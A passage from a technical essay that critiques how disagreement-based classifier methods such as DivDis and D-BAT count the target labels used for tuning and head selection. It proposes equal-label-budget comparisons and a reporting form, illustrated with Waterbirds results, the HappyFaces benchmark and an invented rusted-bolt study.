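Canavan and colleagues also combined up to 256 probes in the hope that at least one would track the intended concept, which is the same idea behind diverse heads. This only partly helped. Their evaluation includes a small oracle choice, which they disclose. A probe trained without labels divides statements into two sets but doesn't show which set is true, so they used the correct labels to pick the direction that scored higher. This choice uses one bit of label information, the same as choosing between two heads.

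### Averaging the heads

A user can also average the heads' predictions instead of choosing one head. Pagliardini and colleagues report test accuracy, in percent, for single networks and for the averaged predictions of two networks. They chose each single D-BAT network by its accuracy on labeled validation images.

| Dataset, and source of the unlabeled images | Ordinary, single | Ordinary, average | D-BAT, single | D-BAT, average |
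|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, target | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 87.5 |
| Camelyon17, target | 80.3 | 80.9 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 80.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 85.9 |
| Office-Home, target | 50.4 | 52.0 | 51.1 | 52.7 |
| Office-Home, another domain | 51.7 | 53.9 | 51.7 | 54.5 |

On Waterbirds and Camelyon17, averaging scores 1.2 to 2.9 points lower than choosing the better network. That is a modest loss for not needing labels at this step, although α was still chosen using labels. On Office-Home, averaging does better than choosing, but ordinary networks gain about as much from it, so most of the benefit comes from averaging rather than disagreement.

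The table leaves out the three synthetic datasets with complete correlation, for which Pagliardini and colleagues report no averages. Averaging should do worst on these datasets. If a perfect bird head and a perfect background head are equally confident, their average is a tie on every image where they disagree, which gives 75% accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and 50% in the worst group. If the background head is more confident, as it may well be when the background is easier to learn, the average gives the same prediction as the background head. Rubinstein and colleagues also consider combining networks by averaging their weights. This also produces a single classifier without target labels, so the r/2 limit still applies.

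### Flagging disagreement for a person

A system can answer when the heads agree and refer the input to a person when they disagree, instead of averaging their predictions. The r/2 argument doesn't apply, because the person supplies the missing information. With two perfect heads, the system makes no mistakes on the inputs it answers itself, but it refers a share r of all inputs. That share is about 600 of the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images, but would be only about 60 at a mix rate of 0.05.

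Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether disagreement between D-BAT's networks can flag unfamiliar images. They trained pairs of networks to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, using the other digits as unlabeled data. They blended a 0 and a 1 in varying proportions, including some that extrapolated beyond either original. Ordinary pairs gave uncertain predictions only near the class boundary, while D-BAT pairs also did so for strange images far from it. All the pairs had a test accuracy of about 99%.

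In a second test, they trained ensembles of four networks on five classes from CIFAR-10 and showed them images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9. Most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7, but their accuracy on the original task was 0.8 points lower.

Both experiments use unfamiliar objects rather than familiar objects in new combinations, so they don't show how many ducks in fields the heads would flag. Confidence may be a poor substitute for diverse heads, however. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical problems with political value statements that have no objectively correct answer, and every label-free method they tested produced nearly as much confidence on the political statements as on the mathematical problems.

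Flagging avoids the choice of a head but still depends on the diversity weight. If the weight is too small, the system flags almost nothing and makes the same mistakes as an ordinary classifier, and if it is too large, people waste time on inputs that are not ambiguous. With D-BAT, a head that reverses the first one's predictions would send every input to a person. Pagliardini and colleagues don't explain how they chose the α of 0.2 in the CIFAR-10 test, which is 200,000 times the value they chose for Camelyon17. A user who knows the approximate mix rate can at least check that the share of flagged inputs is close to it.

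Each decision on a flagged input is also a target label. If the heads have learned two clean concepts, the first few decisions will show which head is right, and the user can drop the other and stop flagging. Flagging is then active querying during use, and anyone reporting the result should count those decisions as target labels. Keeping both heads makes more sense when nobody foresaw the second concept, or when new cases may arise where neither head is reliable.

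## Comparing methods at an equal label budget and reporting the result

When one head is good and the other is bad, a few target labels are enough to pick the good one. In the DivDis paper, Lee and colleagues rely on this for their boldest claim, that DivDis with 4 target labels outperforms two fine-tuning methods with 128. But those label counts leave out several other things the methods used, possibly including labels for tuning.

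### Four labels against 128

Lee and colleagues ran the comparison on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 labeled target images. DivDis used the labels only to choose between its two heads. The first baseline was ordinary training on the source data plus the same number of images that break the correlation. The second was last-layer retraining, from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). It trains an ordinary network on the source data, then replaces the final layer with one trained on a small set with equal numbers from every group.

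Last-layer retraining made much better use of the labels than ordinary training did, and DivDis did better than both, even when the labeled images were random rather than ones on which its heads disagreed. This is plausible, because DivDis uses the labels only to choose between two finished classifiers, while a new last layer on a ResNet-50 has to learn weights for 2,048 features. But DivDis soon stops improving, because more labels can't raise its accuracy once it has found the better head, while retraining can continue to improve.

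The comparison favored the baselines in one respect, because their images had to come from particular groups. Only 11% of the Waterbirds validation images show waterbirds on land, so finding the 32 needed for a balanced set of 128 requires labeling about 290 random images. Finding 128 exceptions requires labeling about 256. Anyone starting from unlabeled target images would therefore have to label at least twice the claimed 128.

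DivDis had an advantage too, because it trained on the 1,199 validation images without their labels, and neither baseline used them.

### Counting the labels used for tuning

The DivDis paper doesn't explain how Lee and colleagues chose λ1 = 10. If they set it without looking at target accuracy, DivDis used 4 labels. If they chose it through a search scored on the Waterbirds validation set, the total could be as high as 1,203.

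The baselines also have settings to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues use half of the validation set to tune the strength of a penalty that makes the new layer ignore most features. On the original Waterbirds, retraining reached 92.9% accuracy in the worst group with this penalty and 87.7% without it. A baseline with only 4 labels has no labels left for tuning, and the DivDis paper doesn't report how it set the penalty.

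Lee and colleagues' search on the original Waterbirds shows roughly how much label information tuning can use. They searched 16 combinations of weights with two heads each, or 32 candidates. Choosing among them conveys at most 5 bits, but one of those bits can decide between bird and background before anyone formally chooses a head. For example, a paper might always report the second head to avoid using labels at that stage. If that head learns the bird under some weights and the background under others, choosing the weights by target accuracy also selects a head that learned the bird.

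Making this choice reliably can take many labels. For 32 candidates, a gap of 0.1 between the best two and 95% confidence, the head-selection bound gives 2(ln 64 − ln 0.05) / 0.1², or about 1,431 random target labels. The whole Waterbirds validation set has 1,199. The same formula limits how far the selected candidate can fall short of the best one, whatever the gap between them:

| Random target labels | Largest shortfall with 2 heads, in points | Largest shortfall with 32 candidates, in points |
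|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74 | 95 |
| 128 | 26 | 33 |
| 1,199 | 9 | 11 |

With 4 labels, the formula guarantees nothing in either case.

But the bound is pessimistic. If each rival differs from the best candidate on only a fifth of the images, a normal approximation gives about 165 labels for a gap of 0.1. Labeling the images that best separate the candidates should reduce the number further. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* tested such a method on 26 tasks and reduced the labeling needed to find the best model by over 70% compared with the previous best method. And if several weights work about equally well, it hardly matters which one the user picks. About 200 labels may therefore be enough to tune DivDis, which is still about 50 times the 4 in the claim.

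### What the same labels achieve in training

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group-labeled data should use it to find a better model instead of just tuning hyperparameters. Their results on Waterbirds support this. The table compares these results with those of DivDis on Waterbirds-CC.

| Method | Source images used in training | Further labeled images used in training | Worst-group accuracy |
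|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Without exceptions | None (16 labels choose the head) | 82.4 |
| New last layer on an ordinary network | Without exceptions | Up to 240 exceptions | 89.9 |
| New last layer on an ImageNet network | None | Validation images | 88.7 |
| Whole ImageNet network, fine-tuned | None | Validation images | 89.3 |
| New last layer on an ordinary network | With exceptions | Validation images | 92.9 |

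The third and fourth rows are the most informative because those networks never trained on the source data. Someone with 1,199 labeled target images for tuning λ1 could discard the source data, train on the target images and get a better bird classifier than DivDis produced. The second row is closest to Waterbirds-CC because the 240 exceptions are the images that Lee and colleagues removed. The network in that row scored 31.9% before retraining.

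The last-layer results were tuned with validation labels and group annotations, so the second row used up to 1,439 labels beyond the source data, not 240. Kirichenko and colleagues describe retraining on about 500 validation images, but they average ten fits on different balanced subsets, which together cover nearly the whole validation set. Differences of a few points between the two papers mean little because the training recipes differ. An ordinary network trained on data with no exceptions scored 7.0% in one paper and 31.9% in the other.

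Last-layer retraining needs little tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the original network with eight combinations of settings, and its worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% after. A replication, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), found a similar gain on Waterbirds, from 72.9% to 92.6%, but questions whether the classifier has stopped using every unwanted feature.

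A new last layer can only use features the network has already learned. Waterbirds is an easy case because ImageNet pretraining provides good features for birds, and last-layer retraining reached only 53.9% without it. When the paired digits and vehicles were completely correlated, retraining recovered the vehicle about as well as it did from a network trained only on digits, which scored 61.4%. DivDis scored over 75% on a similar dataset, though that figure is average accuracy and the 61.4% appears to be worst-group accuracy. Disagreement-based training can help most when ordinary training hardly learns the intended feature.

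In *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, an object detection study, Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026) also gave every variant the same labels. They adapted car and pedestrian detectors to fog and new street scenes, with correct labels for a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the target images. Adding these images to training as ordinary examples raised AP50, a standard detection score out of 100, by 1.7 to 18.3 points. They then tried ten ways of also using the labels to guide training on the unlabeled images, but none consistently beat the plain approach. One of the ten resembles tuning a weight, because it used the labeled images as a validation set for choosing confidence thresholds. Its effect ranged from a gain of 3.7 points to a loss of 3.6.

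With 5% of the images labeled and the strongest of the four adaptation methods, the ten variants averaged 0.9 points below plain training. Two bad variants account for the whole deficit, and the other eight averaged 0.2 points above plain training. All ten variants also trained on the labels, so the study doesn't test using labels only for tuning, and it doesn't include disagreeing heads. Still, it suggests that most of the value of a few hundred labels comes from training on them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that future methods in their field should have to beat this baseline, and the same standard would suit DivDis and D-BAT.

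### How to run an equal-budget comparison

Before training, the experimenter should divide the labeled target images into separate, fixed sets for tuning, choosing the head and testing. In one experiment, *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) similarly keeps the examples whose labels a method may request permanently apart from the evaluation examples. It reports the number of labels used beside the maximum allowed, and confirms that changing the evaluation labels doesn't change which models the method chooses. Anyone can repeat this check by shuffling the test labels, rerunning the whole procedure and confirming that it selects the same model.

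Every baseline should get the same labels used to tune the diverse heads and choose among them, and should be allowed to train on those labels. Baselines that can use the unlabeled target images should get those too. The baselines should include at least an ordinary network with a new last layer and an ordinary ensemble with one member chosen using the labels. *Project and Probe* (2023) would be another good baseline. It extracts a few independent features for adapting a classifier with little data, and on Waterbirds even a very small set of these features captures both the bird and the background.

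The last-layer baseline doesn't necessarily need group annotations. A random sample of Waterbirds validation images has balanced backgrounds, so weighting the two classes equally roughly balances the groups. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* found that, averaged over four datasets, class-balanced retraining without group annotations achieved 94% of the worst-group accuracy of group-balanced retraining. Retraining with neither group annotations nor class balancing achieved 76%.

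Exact balance may not matter much either. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculated the accuracy of an idealized classifier for 117,649 mixes of four groups. Equal groups gave an average accuracy across groups of 0.921, and the best tenth of the mixes all scored above 0.918.

The choice of which images to label can favor one method over another. Images on which the DivDis heads disagree are ideal for DivDis but may be less useful to a baseline. A baseline that selects the images it is uncertain about can miss the confident mistakes that *Active Learning of Robust Models* warns about. The simplest solution is to run the comparison once with randomly chosen images for every method and once with each method choosing its own.

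Papers should report results side by side for a diversity weight chosen with source data alone, with unlabeled target data and with the oracle, using the same rule for choosing the head, because reporting only the oracle result hides any gap between them. If the oracle result is much better than the other two, the training method works but nobody yet knows how to tune it without target labels.

Finally, the experimenter should limit how often anyone looks at the test score, ideally to once per finished method and random seed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention an alternative from differential privacy, adding random noise to each accuracy before reporting it. The noise hides small differences between settings, so repeated queries are less useful for tuning.

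### What the HappyFaces rules allow

The company Aligned AI built a benchmark called HappyFaces for this kind of ambiguity. Each image shows a face, smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labeled training images, the word always matches the expression. The unlabeled images include all four combinations, and an entrant must produce one classifier for the word and another for the expression. The benchmark also has a labeled validation set with equal numbers of each combination, and a hidden test set with a similar mix.

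One score is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate. The other is average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%. The best results in the announcement were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903. A score of 0.75 is easy to get because two copies of the word classifier would be right about every word and half of the expressions.

The rules forbid using any information about which combination an unlabeled image belongs to, but the announcement sets no limit on using the validation labels for tuning. An entrant could train a model with each of 50 diversity weights and submit the one that does best on the validation set. The validation labels cover both the word and the expression, so they are as informative as group annotations.

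The hidden test set can reveal a model that happens to suit the particular validation images, but it would not reveal that a weight was tuned with target labels. A weight that works on a balanced validation set should also work on a test set with the same balance. A high test score is therefore good evidence that a method can learn both features, but it gives no evidence that a user could have tuned the method without target labels.

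Entrants also know something about the mix rate, because the scores depend on it. Aligned AI itself entered a version of its method tuned for low mix rates. To test the tuning as well as the training, a stricter competition could require each entrant to submit a rule for choosing the settings, then apply that rule to a second hidden dataset with a different pair of features and no validation labels.

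### A reporting form

Consider an invented study of a classifier that detects rusted bolts in photographs of bridges. In the source photographs, the inspector has placed a yellow ruler beside every rusted bolt and beside no others. The target photographs come from a phone app whose users place the ruler beside any bolt. The researchers could report the study like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
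| Source data | 6,000 labeled photographs, with a ruler beside every rusted bolt |
| Unlabeled target data | 3,000 photographs, taken at random from the app |
| Method | DivDis with two heads, a number fixed in advance |
| Settings from earlier work | Pretrained ResNet-50, learning rate, data augmentation |
| Diversity weights | 8 values, from a range chosen in a pilot with 40 target labels |
| Stopping time | 5,000 steps, fixed in advance |
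| Labels for tuning the weight | 200 random target photographs, for the oracle result only |
| Labels for choosing the head | 16 photographs, a random sample of those in dispute |
| Group annotations | None |
| Test labels | 1,000, with one score for each method and selection rule |
| Baseline | New last layer on an ordinary network, trained on the same labels |

| How the researchers chose the weight | Target labels before testing | DivDis | New last layer |
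|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 56 | 72% | 74% |
| Unlabeled target data | 56 | 81% | 74% |
| Oracle | 256 | 84% | 88% |

The 40 pilot labels count in every row because the researchers used them to decide which weights to try. Without the form, a paper might describe the first two results as needing only 16 labels. The standard error of each accuracy is at most 1.4 points, so the first row doesn't show which method is better. DivDis is clearly better in the second row. In the third, the 200 tuning labels improved DivDis by 3 points but improved the baseline far more, because the baseline trained on them.

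DivDis does 4 points worse than the baseline when both have the same label budget. If the researchers reported only the oracle result for DivDis beside the baseline with 56 labels, DivDis would appear to do 10 points better.

### When a few labels are cheap

An equal label budget matters even when labels are quick to collect, because every method can then use the extra labels. A practitioner could reasonably find this too strict. Labeling 200 photographs of bolts might take an hour, and an engineer who can spare the hour has no reason to care whether a method used 4 labels or 204. But the engineer in the invented study should deploy the new last layer, and can only find that out from a comparison that gives it the same 256 labels.

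Nobody can count all the labels behind a pretrained network or a default learning rate, so the form lists those settings without a number. Early research also deserves some leeway. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that an algorithm with no good selection rule can still be useful to later research. A paper that introduces a new disagreement term may only need to show that the term can separate two features. In that case, one sentence on how many target labels were used for tuning would be enough.

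The objection is weakest when correct labels are expensive or unavailable, as with sensor tampering. Developers then need results for weights chosen using only source data or unlabeled target data, with no target labels used in the pilot either.
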